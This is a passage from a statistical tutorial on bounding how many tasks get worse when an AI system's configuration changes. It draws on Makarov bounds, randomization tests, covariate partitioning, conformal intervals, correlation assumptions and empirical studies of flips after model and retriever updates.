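Here S_A², S_B² and S_D² are the variances of A's outcomes, B's outcomes and the differences across the whole test set. The two groups have sizes n_A and n_B, and n is their total. Analysts usually drop the last term because they cannot estimate it, which tends to make the standard error too large. With 500 tasks per configuration in the running example, dropping it gives a standard error of 2.4 points, while the bounds on S_D² put the correct value between 1.5 and 2.3.

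More varied differences make the estimated average difference more precise because errors in the two groups can cancel. Suppose that by chance A receives an unusually large share of the tasks it does well on, so its average is too high. Those tasks are missing from B's group. If B would have done badly on them, B's average is also too high, and the error in the difference between the two averages is smaller.

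### What random assignment alone can show about a test set

For a fixed test set, random assignment also lets the evaluator draw conclusions about how many inputs got worse. The method starts from R. A. Fisher's 1935 test of the hypothesis that a treatment does not change any outcome. If that hypothesis is true, every input would have had the same score under the other configuration, so the evaluator can fill in all the missing scores. A computer then randomly reassigns the inputs many times and records how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the one observed.

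*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows that many tests of this kind reject more than the hypothesis of no change. When a one-sided test finds that B's scores are too low for that hypothesis, it also rejects the hypothesis that B did not lower the score on any input, even if the effects vary from input to input. This addresses a long-standing objection to the test, that hardly anyone believes the hypothesis of no change.

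They then extend the method to hypotheses such as "at most 14 inputs lost more than c". For an input that ran under B, the missing A score is the B score plus whatever the input lost. The evaluator gives the hypothesis its best chance in two steps:

1. Add c to every score observed under B, as if each of those inputs had lost exactly c.
2. Move the 14 inputs with the lowest B scores to the top of the ranking, as if they had suffered unlimited losses.

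If the adjusted B scores still rank too low for random assignment to explain, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis and conclude that at least 15 inputs lost more than c. The method uses ranks because an unlimited loss would dominate an average but only moves an input to the end of a ranking. Repeating the test with other numbers of inputs and values of c gives confidence limits for every quantile of the differences. These limits hold simultaneously, so the evaluator can examine all of them without correcting for multiple tests.

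Caughey and colleagues apply the method to a study of benzene and chromosome damage. They match 20 exposed people with 20 unexposed people and treat exposure as random within this group. With 90% confidence, exposure harms at least 15 of the 40, and harms at least 9 of them by 5 or more on the study's scale. A conventional analysis, which assumes that benzene has the same effect on everyone, gives a lower limit of 14.2 on that effect. Without that assumption, 14.2 is a lower limit only on the effect for the worst-affected person. All these figures depend on the matching, because the study did not assign exposure at random. An evaluation that assigns inputs at random avoids this weakness.

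The limits apply only to the inputs in the test set. To generalise beyond it, Ruiz and Madrid Padilla treat the inputs as a random sample from a larger stream and calculate margins of error for the estimated Makarov bounds. In a randomized experiment, these margins depend only on the sample size and the confidence level. They cover every possible loss at once, so an evaluator can choose which loss to report after seeing the data.

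### Two improvements from 2026

The strength of a randomisation test depends on how it weights the ranks. The Wilcoxon statistic adds up the ranks in one group, while Stephenson statistics give extra weight to the highest ranks, and the analyst has to choose how much. Kim and colleagues show how much this choice can matter using an experiment on 233 fourth-grade teachers, 164 of whom took a course on teaching electric circuits. The outcome was the change in each teacher's own knowledge of the subject. Four different weightings gave 90% lower limits of 21%, 34%, 50% and 52% on the share of teachers who benefited.

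Choosing the most favourable weighting after seeing the results would make the stated confidence level false. Kim and colleagues take the smallest p-value from the four tests and compare it with the smallest p-values that random reassignments would produce. This accounts for the choice among tests and loses less power than the standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The combined test implies that at least 50% of the teachers benefited.

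That result comes from analysing the teachers as a single pool, but the experiment randomized them separately within seven research sites. When Kim and colleagues account for the sites, two versions of the combined test give 31% and 34%, and the single statistics give 23% to 28%. About a third is therefore better supported than the figure of roughly half in the paper's abstract. If an AI evaluation randomizes separately within task categories, its analysis should likewise account for those categories.

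Even the best of these rank tests might leave some information unused. Du and Li show that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two groups' distribution functions, uses all of it in large samples. Finding that gap means searching over thresholds, as in the Makarov bounds. They prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting confidence limits become at least as tight as the sharp bounds as the test set grows.

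To find the lower limit for a quantile of the differences, the evaluator uses the observed scores to calculate the Makarov bound for a somewhat lower quantile. With 500 inputs per configuration and 90% confidence, the quantile shifts down by about 7.7 percentage points, so the limit for the median is the bound for roughly the 42nd percentile. In the evenly spread example, this lowers the limit for the median difference from −0.50 to about −0.58. With 50,000 inputs per configuration, the limit would be about −0.51.

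Du and Li apply the test to an experiment that randomly assigned 2,200 people to vocabulary or mathematics training. They estimate how much vocabulary training, compared with mathematics training, changed each person's later vocabulary score. The table gives 90% lower limits in points.

| Percentile of individual effects | Wilcoxon | Stephenson | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | no limit | −9 | −7 |
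| 50th | no limit | −4 | −3 |
| 70th | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| 80th | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90th | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the limit of 1 at the 80th percentile means that at least a fifth of the participants gained a point or more. The limit for the median is −3, so the data do not rule out that half the participants lost up to three points, though vocabulary training seems unlikely to cause such losses. Sampling error explains little of this low limit, because the limit was also −3 when Du and Li used only half the participants. Adjusting for each person's score before the training raised it to −2.

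## Narrowing the bounds with information about each input

Overall success rates leave out what the evaluator knows about individual tasks, such as their type or length. Suppose the running example contains two types of task, and the evaluator recorded each task's type before running it.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| A succeeds | 97.5% | 10% | 80% |
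| B succeeds | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Negative flips within the type | 2.5% to 5% | 0% to 10% | |
| Negative flips as a share of all tasks | 2% to 4% | 0% to 2% | 2% to 6% |

The overall success rates have not changed, but the possible share of negative flips has narrowed from 0–15% of tasks to 2–6%. The evaluator gets the new range by applying the earlier formulas to each type and averaging the results, weighted by each type's share.

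The upper limit falls because most of B's failures are on hard tasks, where A rarely succeeds. In 1,000 tasks, B would fail 40 easy ones and 110 hard ones. A would succeed on only 20 of the hard tasks, so at most 20 of B's hard failures can be negative flips. Adding the 40 easy failures gives an upper limit of 60 negative flips.

The lower limit rises because B does 2.5 percentage points worse than A on easy tasks. At least 2% of all tasks must therefore be negative flips, even though B is better on average. A small experiment with 400 easy tasks under each configuration would barely establish that B does worse on them, because the standard error of the 2.5-point gap would be about 1.3 points.

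Knowing the task type also helps with questions about a single logged run. If B failed a customer's refund, the overall success rates alone did not narrow the probability that A would have completed it. Once the type is known, that probability is between 50% and 100% for an easy task and between 0% and 18% for a hard one.

Information of this kind can never widen the bounds. Any pairing of outcomes that fits the success rates within each type also fits the overall rates, so the extra information can only rule pairings out. But it may not narrow the bounds either. Suppose the evaluator instead groups tasks by language, and A and B succeed on 90% and 95% of the English tasks and on 70% and 75% of an equal number of French ones. The upper limits are 5% and 25%, which average to 15%, and both lower limits are zero. The range is still 0% to 15%, even though language predicts success.

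### The sharp bounds for any set of features

Kallus extends the calculation to any recorded features, including continuous ones such as prompt length. Write a(x) and b(x) for the success rates of A and B among inputs with features x. The sharp bounds on the share of negative flips are

E[max(0, a(X) − b(X))] ≤ P(Y(A) = 1 and Y(B) = 0) ≤ E[min(a(X), 1 − b(X))]

where E averages over the features X of all inputs. The distance between the two ends is

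E[min(a(X), 1 − a(X), b(X), 1 − b(X))]

In the example, this is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 4 percentage points. It is zero only if the features fully predict the outcome under at least one configuration, which is Kallus's condition for exact identification. For example, if the evaluator always knew whether A would succeed, they could calculate the exact value from B's failure rate on the tasks that A would complete.

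The features therefore do not have to predict which tasks will flip. This helps because Sheng and Lu found no universal signal that predicts which answers get worse after a model update.

The same bounds apply when an operator sends different inputs to different configurations. In the example, sending easy tasks to A and hard tasks to B would succeed on 87% of tasks, more than either configuration alone. Switching to this arrangement from using A for everything would move only the hard tasks, so negative flips could not exceed 2%. Between 0% and 4% of tasks would still have done better under the configuration they were not sent to. Kallus shows that the lower end of this range is always zero when every group goes to the configuration with the better average.

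### Features an evaluator can use

Useful features for an AI evaluation include:

- the task's type, length and language, and the tools it requires
- the user's earlier requests and the success of earlier runs on similar tasks
- the results of other models on the same input, such as a cheap model's attempt in isolation
- the results of A or B in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment in which actions have no real consequences

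A sandbox result can be useful even if the sandbox reproduces the live system poorly. When the result is used only as a feature, random assignment keeps the bounds valid, and poor reproduction only makes them wider. The evaluator must collect the result the same way for every input, not just for those that later fail.

All features must be fixed before the live run, because the configuration can affect anything recorded afterwards, such as the number of steps an agent took, the length of its transcript or the user's complaints. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) likewise excludes variables that arise after treatment.

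Breaking this rule can produce false bounds. Suppose that A and B give the same result on every task, and both succeed on 80%. A retries exactly the tasks it goes on to fail. B retries half of the tasks it goes on to complete, and no others. Among runs without a retry, A always succeeds and B succeeds two-thirds of the time. Grouping by retries would give a lower bound of 23% on the share of tasks that are negative flips, when there are none. The bound is wrong because the tasks without a retry under A are not the same tasks as those without a retry under B.

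### How searching for groups makes bounds falsely narrow

Dividing the tasks into finer groups never widens the true bounds. But an evaluator has only estimates of the success rates, so dividing too finely can produce a narrow range that is wrong.

Suppose the running example contains no negative flips, and the evaluator groups its 1,000 tasks by the last two digits of their serial numbers, which are unrelated to success. Each of the 100 groups contains 10 tasks, five run under each configuration. A will do better than B in some groups by chance, and the formula counts A's lead in each of those groups as negative flips. It counts B's leads as zero, so they do not cancel A's. On average, the estimated range would run from about 6.6% to 14.9%, which excludes the true value of zero.

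Using fewer groups does not solve the problem if the evaluator chooses them by looking at the same outcomes. Putting all the serial numbers on which A did better into one group and the rest into another gives the same false lower bound of 6.6%.

*Sample splitting* prevents this. The evaluator chooses the groups using one part of the data and measures the success rates on the other. On these fresh tasks, the expected success rates are again 80% and 85% in both groups, so the false lower bound disappears apart from a small sampling error. The evaluator can then swap the two parts, repeat the procedure and average the results, so that every task contributes to the final estimate. This is called *cross-fitting*.

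### Four groups are enough

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) shows that the sharp bounds never require more than four groups. Each input is grouped by which result is most certain: success under A, failure under A, success under B or failure under B. The same term of the formula applies to every input in a group, so treating those inputs together does not widen the bounds. In the running example, the most certain result is success under A for easy tasks and failure under A for hard ones, so two groups are enough.

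The evaluator does not know these probabilities, so they must use a prediction model to sort the inputs. Liang and Wu train the model on separate data or use cross-fitting, then count successes within each group. A poor model sorts the inputs badly, which widens the bounds, but the bounds are valid even if its predictions are wrong.

The simpler alternative is a *plug-in* estimate, which inserts the predicted success rates directly into the formula. Liang and Wu compare the two methods on simulated trials with 500 participants. In one setting, the treatment harmed 0.1% of people. With a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts each outcome from the most similar cases, the plug-in bounds ran from 2.5% to 11.7% on average and missed the true value in all 1,000 trials. The partitioning bounds ran from 0.1% to 15.2% on average and contained the true value in 77% of trials. They missed it in the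 rest because they don't account for sampling error, as Liang and Wu's confidence intervals do.

Liang and Wu also apply the method to a trial of HIV treatments, comparing a combination of two drugs with one of the drugs alone. The outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had risen after about 20 weeks. The share of patients whose count rose was 11.9 percentage points higher with the combination. Without patient characteristics, the share harmed could be between 0% and 43.6%. By using these characteristics in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, they narrow the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%.

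The lower figure is not evidence of harm, because even a 75% confidence interval includes zero. The upper figure depends somewhat on the analysis. Five other models gave upper limits between 32.9% and 35.8%, and the random forest gave 34.4% when the researchers split the data into five parts instead of two. Reporting only the narrowest result would be another kind of search, because it would mean choosing the analysis by its outcome.

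### Kallus's estimator and the French job seekers

Kallus uses predictions similarly but does not form explicit groups. For the upper bound, a model trained on other parts of the data chooses, for each input, whichever it predicts is smaller, A's success rate or B's failure rate. The estimator then averages the recorded outcomes that correspond to the chosen rates, dividing each by the probability of its assignment. If a fair coin decides the assignment, each of these outcomes counts double. The estimator also uses predicted success rates to reduce noise, and errors in these predictions do not bias the result when the assignment probabilities are known.

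A wrong choice replaces the smaller rate with the larger one, so it can only make the upper bound too high. For example, choosing B's failure rate for hard tasks gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%, the same upper bound as without any features. Similarly, a wrong choice can only make the lower bound too low. If the models are accurate enough, the estimates approach the sharp bounds as the sample grows, and ordinary confidence intervals apply.

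Kallus tests the method on a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from private firms. The outcome was whether participants found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would slightly raise the average re-employment rate, so a policymaker might well approve the change.

Without background characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is zero for this change and for the changes from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. With the characteristics, all three lower bounds and their lower confidence limits are above zero. The characteristics were not very informative, but they were enough to show that each change would leave some people out of work who would otherwise have found a job. Kallus notes that the data cannot show who these people are, and suggests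 looking first at groups for which the average effect is negative.

### Dual bounds for scores, times and other outcomes

Grouping also tightens the bounds for numerical outcomes. Lee (2023), in *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects*, calculates the Makarov bounds separately for inputs with the same features, and notes that averaging these bounds gives tighter overall bounds when the features are correlated with the outcomes. However, this requires estimating the full distribution of outcomes for each set of features, which is hard when there are many features.

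*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) gives a method that stays valid in randomized experiments even if those estimates are completely wrong. The method replaces the comparison of two outcomes with two separate scores, one for each configuration.

The earlier question of how many tasks take more than 30 seconds longer with B than with A shows how this works. Each task gets two scores. The first is 1 if B takes more than 90 seconds and 0 otherwise, and the second is −1 if A takes more than 60 seconds and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to 1 only if B takes more than 90 seconds and A takes at most 60, which means the task takes more than 30 seconds longer with B. Otherwise they add up to zero or less. The average total therefore cannot exceed the share of tasks that slow down this much, however the outcomes pair up. Each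 score involves only one configuration, so the evaluator can estimate the two averages from different tasks. In the example, the averages are 5% and −1%, which add up to the same 4% as before.

Any pair of thresholds 30 seconds apart will do, so the evaluator can use different thresholds for different inputs, perhaps 90 and 60 seconds for research tasks and 40 and 10 for simple lookups. In optimisation theory, the fact that every permitted choice gives a valid bound is called *weak duality*. *Strong duality* means that some choice gives the sharp bound exactly. Ji and colleagues use a prediction model to look for that choice:

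1. Fit any model of the outcomes to one part of the data, and use it to choose the scores for each input.
2. Apply these scores to the recorded outcomes in the other part, and average them, dividing each by the probability of its assignment.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error to obtain a lower confidence limit.

Upper bounds work the same way with the signs reversed. The analyst can also use cross-fitting, but its guarantee needs further conditions, which Ji and colleagues expect to hold except in unusual cases. They also provide a procedure for trying several models and reporting the tightest bound, which uses the multiplier bootstrap to widen the margin of error to account for the choice.

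Ji and colleagues first apply their method to an experiment in Virginia that offered randomly chosen people a free subscription to the *Washington Post*. They bound the probability of sufficiency introduced earlier, which here is the probability that the offer would lead someone to vote who would not otherwise have voted. The data cover 2,400 people and 43 background characteristics, including whether they had voted before.

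| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 5.6% | 96.6% |
| Dual bounds, logistic regression | 3.8% | 36.5% |
| Dual bounds, nearest neighbours | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Plug-in bounds, nearest neighbours | 19.2% | 36.6% |

Using the characteristics narrows the range by more than half, mostly by identifying people who were very unlikely to vote with or without the offer. The plug-in lower bound of 19.2% is not believable. The offer raised turnout by an estimated 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so the data do not rule out that it changed nobody's behaviour. With the same nearest-neighbour model, the dual lower bound is zero.

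The second application concerns South African job seekers who received test results that they could show to employers. Ji and colleagues estimate the effect on weekly working hours among people who would have had a job with or without the results. An AI evaluator would face a similar problem when comparing completion times on tasks that both configurations complete. Using background characteristics narrows the range for the effect from between −6.6 and 2.7 hours to between −4.7 and 1.2 hours. Both ranges assume that receiving the results never prevented anyone from having a job, and both include zero, so hours could have risen or fallen.

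The third application concerns how much American households gain on average from access to a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, counting any household's loss as zero. With the most accurate model, the average gain lies between about $5,600 and $47,300. The nearest-neighbour model gives a lower bound of $4,500 with the dual method and $10,100 with the plug-in method. Access was not random, so the dual bounds are no longer guaranteed unconditionally and depend partly on how well the analysts model who had access.

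### An interval for the missing outcome of one input

The methods above bound shares and averages over many inputs. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed, gives a range for a single input. Lei and Candès apply it to counterfactuals.

Suppose that B took 70 seconds on a task, and the operator wants to know how long A would have taken. The evaluator can build a 90% interval from the tasks that ran under A:

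1. Divide these tasks into a training set and a calibration set, with 99 tasks in the calibration set.
2. Use the training set to fit a model that predicts a low and a high value for A's time from the features.
3. For each calibration task, record how far A's actual time fell outside the predicted range. If it fell inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
4. Sort these 99 numbers, take the 90th smallest, and extend the predicted range for the new task by that amount at both ends.

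If the model predicts that A takes 20 to 45 seconds and the 90th number is 5, the interval for A is 15 to 50 seconds. B took 70 seconds, so it was between 20 and 55 seconds slower than A on this input.

The 90% comes from random assignment. A coin toss sent this task to B, so it is comparable with the tasks that went to A. If A had run it, its number would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and so would have a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument works for any sample size and any model, although a poor model gives wide intervals. It also works when the assignment probabilities vary with the features, but the guarantee is only approximate if those probabilities are unknown.

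If the task has not run under either configuration, the evaluator can build a 95% interval for each outcome and subtract one interval from the other. The resulting interval has at least 90% coverage for the difference but is often very wide. Lei and Candès also propose building intervals for the logged tasks first, then training a model to predict those intervals from the features. The version with a coverage guarantee is still conservative. A version without the guarantee gave much shorter intervals in their simulations and still reached the intended coverage.

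Confidence intervals for the average effect among similar inputs can be much narrower than these intervals, but they are not designed to cover individual effects. In the same simulations, 95% confidence intervals from two popular machine-learning methods for average effects covered far fewer than 95% of individual effects.

The conformal guarantee is an average over inputs. If 80% of tasks are easy, a 90% interval could cover the missing outcome on every easy task but only half of the hard ones (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%). An evaluator with enough data can calibrate easy and hard tasks separately, which gives a guarantee for each type. This can't be done for every possible combination of features, because a detailed enough description fits only one task and leaves no similar runs to calibrate against. Lei and Candès cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no useful interval can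 guarantee its coverage for every value of the features.

The guarantee also does not hold for runs that someone picks out because of their results, as happens after an incident. In the running example, predicting that A succeeds on every easy task and fails on every hard one is correct for 96% of tasks. For the easy tasks that B failed, the prediction is always that A would have succeeded, but under the bounds for easy tasks this could be correct for only half of them.

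## Assumptions about how the two outcomes vary together

The true share of negative flips in the running example is probably below the 15% limit, because both configurations are likely to fail some of the same tasks. Narrowing the range on this basis requires an assumption about how the two outcomes vary together. With only one run per task, an analyst can sometimes refute such an assumption but can rarely confirm it. Manski (2025) describes this dilemma in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. Richer data can ease the dilemma but not remove it.

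Here a and b are again the success rates of A and B.

| Assumption | Formal statement | Negative flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B never does worse | Y(B) ≥ Y(A) for every input | 0% | 5% |
| Same ranking | One ranking of the inputs determines both outcomes | 0% | 5% |
| Independence | P(both succeed) = ab | 12% | 29% |
| Non-negative dependence | P(both succeed) ≥ ab | 0% to 12% | 5% to 29% |
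| None | | 0% to 15% | 5% to 35% |

### B never does worse than A

The strongest assumption is *monotonicity*, which Kim (2018), in *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems*, calls monotone treatment response. It means that B succeeds on every task on which A succeeds. Negative flips are then impossible, so the 5-point gain consists entirely of improvements. It also implies that A would have failed the refund task that B failed.

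Sometimes the design of B guarantees this. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studies retrievers, which find relevant passages for a language model to read. One of its baselines returns every passage that either the old or the new retriever found, so it cannot lose a relevant passage that the old one found. The guarantee covers only retrieval, because the extra passages might still confuse the model.

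A retrained model comes with no such guarantee. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This counts against preferring "B broke nothing" because it is the simplest explanation of a log in which B does better.

Sampling error aside, monotonicity fails if B has a lower success rate than A on even one recognisable group of tasks, such as the easy tasks in the earlier example. When the outcome is a time, the assumption fails if more of B's runs than A's exceed some threshold, such as 90 seconds. If an evaluator finds no such group or threshold, the assumption has passed a test, but negative flips may still be common.

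### The same ranking of inputs

*Rank preservation* means that both configurations find the same inputs hard and the same inputs easy. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, express this with a hidden rank U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that determines both outcomes:

Y(A) = F_A⁻¹(U) and Y(B) = F_B⁻¹(U)

Here F_A⁻¹(u) is the outcome at quantile u under A. Under this assumption, the two configurations' successes overlap as much as possible. A succeeds on the easiest 80% of tasks and B on the easiest 85%, so there are no negative flips. Unlike monotonicity, the assumption does not favour B. If the two success rates were swapped, it would imply that exactly 5% of tasks are negative flips.

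For scores, rank preservation determines the missing outcome of every run. If B scored 70 on an input, and 70 is the 40th percentile of B's scores, then A would have scored the 40th percentile of A's scores on that input. This is a very strong assumption, since it implies that every input would get the same score from A and B whenever their score distributions are identical.

The implied rate of negative flips also depends on which inputs are ranked together. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a single ranking of all tasks implies no negative flips, but separate rankings within each type imply a rate of 2%, because B does worse than A on the easy tasks. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the assumption applies across all inputs or only among inputs with the same features.

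If inputs are assigned at random and their ranking is the same under A and B, the slowest tenth of A's runs and the slowest tenth of B's should contain the same mix of task types, apart from chance. If one group is mostly research tasks and the other mostly spreadsheet tasks, the ranking has changed. Kim also describes a weaker assumption, *rank similarity*, which allows an input's rank to vary randomly between treatments. Under this assumption, ranks no longer determine which of A's outcomes belongs with which of B's, so the number of negative flips is not fixed.

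### Independence and non-negative dependence

If the outcomes are independent, A's success on a task does not change the probability that B succeeds. Both then succeed on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of tasks, and negative flips occur on 80% − 68% = 12%. The assumption gives an exact figure, but it is hard to justify for two versions of one system, since a problem such as a missing file would make both fail.

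Independence among tasks of the same type is more plausible. In the example with two types, it gives

0.8 × (0.975 × 0.05) + 0.2 × (0.10 × 0.55) = 5.0%

The two versions of the assumption give very different results because A and B both do better on easy tasks, so their outcomes are related across the whole stream even if they are independent within each task type. Independence across the whole stream is impossible in this example, because the bounds that use task type exclude anything above 6%.

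The weakest of the four assumptions, *non-negative dependence*, is that success under A does not make success under B less likely. Under this assumption, the share of negative flips is between 0% and 12%. Kim gives the general version for numerical outcomes, *positive quadrant dependence*, which means that for every pair of thresholds, the two outcomes both fall at or below their thresholds at least as often as they would if independent.

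That is only 3 points narrower than the range without assumptions, because A and B rarely fail and would both fail on only 3% of tasks if their outcomes were independent. The range would narrow more if A and B each succeeded on half the tasks, with the upper limit falling from 50% to 25%. In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of inputs that could lose half the scale also falls from 50% to 25%.

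*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* treats a positive correlation as a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. Task difficulty similarly affects both outcomes for AI systems. But the assumption can fail when the two configurations have different strengths. Suppose a fifth of tasks need a command line. A completes all of these, but a new safeguard in B blocks three-quarters of them. On the other tasks, A succeeds 75% of the time and B always does. The overall success rates are still 80% and 85%, yet 15% of tasks are negative flips. An evaluator who recorded which tasks need a command line could see that the assumption is false.

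### Correlation as a sensitivity parameter

An evaluator who does not want to commit to any of these assumptions can vary the strength of the dependence and report how the answer changes. The strength is then a *sensitivity parameter*. For pass-or-fail outcomes, *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* uses the ordinary correlation, ρ. If t is the share of tasks on which both configurations succeed,

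ρ = (t − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Write N for the share of negative flips. Since t = a − N, the numerator equals a(1 − b) − N, and rearranging gives

N = a(1 − b) − ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

In the running example, N = 0.12 − 0.143ρ, so each increase of 0.1 in the correlation ρ lowers the rate of negative flips by about 1.4 percentage points.

| Correlation | Negative flips | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
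| −0.21 | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.84 | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The correlations in the table run from −0.21 to 0.84 because the success rates of A and B rule out values outside that range. A correlation of 1 would require A and B to agree on every task, but their success rates differ. A correlation of −1 would require them to disagree on every task, but there must be at least 65% of tasks on which both succeed.

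The upper limit on the correlation also equals √(odds of success under A / odds of success under B), which here is √(4 / 5.67) = 0.84. Any correlation below this limit implies some negative flips, even though B is better on average. When two configurations have nearly equal success rates, the limit is close to 1, so assuming no negative flips means assuming an almost perfect correlation. An evaluator who is confident only that the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.7 can report that between 2.0% and 7.7% of tasks are negative flips.

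The formula also works within groups of similar tasks if it uses the correlation within each group. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the two outcomes are independent within each type but have an overall correlation of 0.49. Using 0.49 for each type would count the effect of task type twice and give an estimate of 2.6% negative flips instead of 5.0%.

### Peña's parameters for benefit and harm

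The correlation formula requires the two success rates, which random assignment provides. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) addresses the case where an unrecorded characteristic affects both who receives a treatment and how well they do. For an AI system, expert users might choose configuration B more often and also give it easier tasks.

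Peña's parameters are the highest and lowest success rates that each treatment could have at any level of the hidden characteristic. They bound the success rate people would have had under the treatment they did not receive, and so the overall success rate of each treatment. The bounds on benefit and harm follow from these overall rates. Each bound depends on only two parameters, so an analyst can plot it as a surface and see which parameter values would change the conclusion.

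In an invented example, patients belong to a majority or a minority group, and the law forbids recording which. Based on the observed data alone, a treatment could harm between 0% and 22% of patients. Using the correct values of Peña's parameters narrows the range to 0% to 18%. If the analyst could record the group, the range would be 0% to 12%. Even then the exact share would remain unknown, because the parameters describe the confounding and do not determine how the two outcomes pair up. *On the Probability of Immunity* (2023) applies the same parameters to the share of people who do well whether or not they are treated.

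One can replace the parameters with a *proxy*, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden characteristic but has no other connection with the treatment or outcome. In Peña's example, the proxy is whether the patient recently sought help for an unrelated illness. Under a condition that can be tested with the data, adjusting for the proxy moves the estimated average effect part of the way towards the true one. If the adjustment makes the treatment look worse, the true effect is at least as bad as the adjusted estimate. If that estimate is below zero, it therefore gives a lower bound on the share harmed.

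### Where a value for the correlation could come from

A simulator can run the same simulated case under both configurations, but matching trial results does not make it a reliable source for how the two outcomes vary together. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) shows that two simulators can make the same predictions about everything a trial could check, yet imply different amounts of harm. In its example, a treatment leads to one of three equally likely health states, and patients in each state then have a 50% risk of a bad outcome. One simulator implies that switching treatments harms nobody, and the other that it harms a third of patients.

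Even that limit of one-third relies on two assumptions: the two stages are independent, and the first treatment affects the final outcome only through the health state. Qi and Xiong let the user state how far each assumption may fail, as a number between 0 and 1. The upper limit rises by half the sum of the two numbers until it reaches one-half, the limit implied by the overall risks alone. The user generally cannot estimate these numbers from the data either.

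Systems that can be run twice on the same items provide more direct evidence. Sheng and Lu's wider study covers five updates of small open-weight language models on six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but negative flips occurred in all 30, making up between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old model's correct answers. The highest figure comes from an update of Mistral on a set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points but the new model failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. Random sampling does not explain these flips, because each model always produced its most probable next token.

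Irankhah and Arif compared BM25, a standard keyword-based retriever, with three neural retrievers on three collections of questions, using five lengths of results list. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results. In all 45 settings, the neural retriever succeeded more often than BM25 but failed on some searches where BM25 had succeeded. When only the top result counted, it failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the searches where BM25 had succeeded.

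In the systems these studies tested, the replacement sometimes did worse. Assuming that another retrained model or new retriever never does worse therefore requires a specific argument.

Both studies publish enough counts to calculate the correlation. The table covers the retrievers' top ten results and the two multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, where no answers were dropped for being too long. It also gives the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the new system succeeds where the old one succeeded, divided by the odds that it succeeds where the old one failed. The odds ratio is 1 when the two outcomes are independent.

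| Comparison | Negative flips, share of all items | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five model updates, MMLU-Pro | 7% to 12% | 0.41 to 0.59 | 7 to 17 |
| Five model updates, GPQA | 8% to 14% | 0.22 to 0.56 | 3 to 15 |
| Three retrievers, Natural Questions | 2% to 3% | 0.27 to 0.39 | 7 to 11 |
| Three retrievers, HotpotQA | 2% | 0.27 to 0.34 | 10 to 15 |
| Three retrievers, FiQA | 4% to 6% | 0.41 to 0.58 | 8 to 19 |

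All 19 correlations are positive, which supports assuming non-negative dependence for updates like these. If the correlation in the running example lies in the same range, 0.22 to 0.59, negative flips make up between 3.6% and 8.9% of tasks. Using the corresponding range of odds ratios instead gives 4.4% to 9.6%.

### Carrying a benchmark's value to a deployment

Applying these numbers to a deployed system assumes that the dependence between outcomes is similar there. Doing so without support for that assumption is what Manski calls *wishful extrapolation*.

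The flip rates themselves do not apply to A and B. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 failed 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. If B failed the same share of the tasks that A passes, which is 80% of them, negative flips would make up 23% of all tasks, but B fails only 15%.

Correlations carry over better, but not reliably. One test uses each language-model update's correlation on MMLU-Pro to predict how many negative flips occur among the 448 questions of GPQA, a harder science benchmark with the same format.

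| Update | Predicted from MMLU-Pro | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37 | 40 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 45 | 61 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 48 | 61 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 41 | 60 |

The predictions are much better than those that assume independence, which range from 81 to 93. But all five are too low, the last by almost a third. Guessing is a likely reason, because a lucky guess by one model does little to predict whether another will be right. The models answered only 28% to 37% of the GPQA questions correctly, and guessing alone would give 25%.

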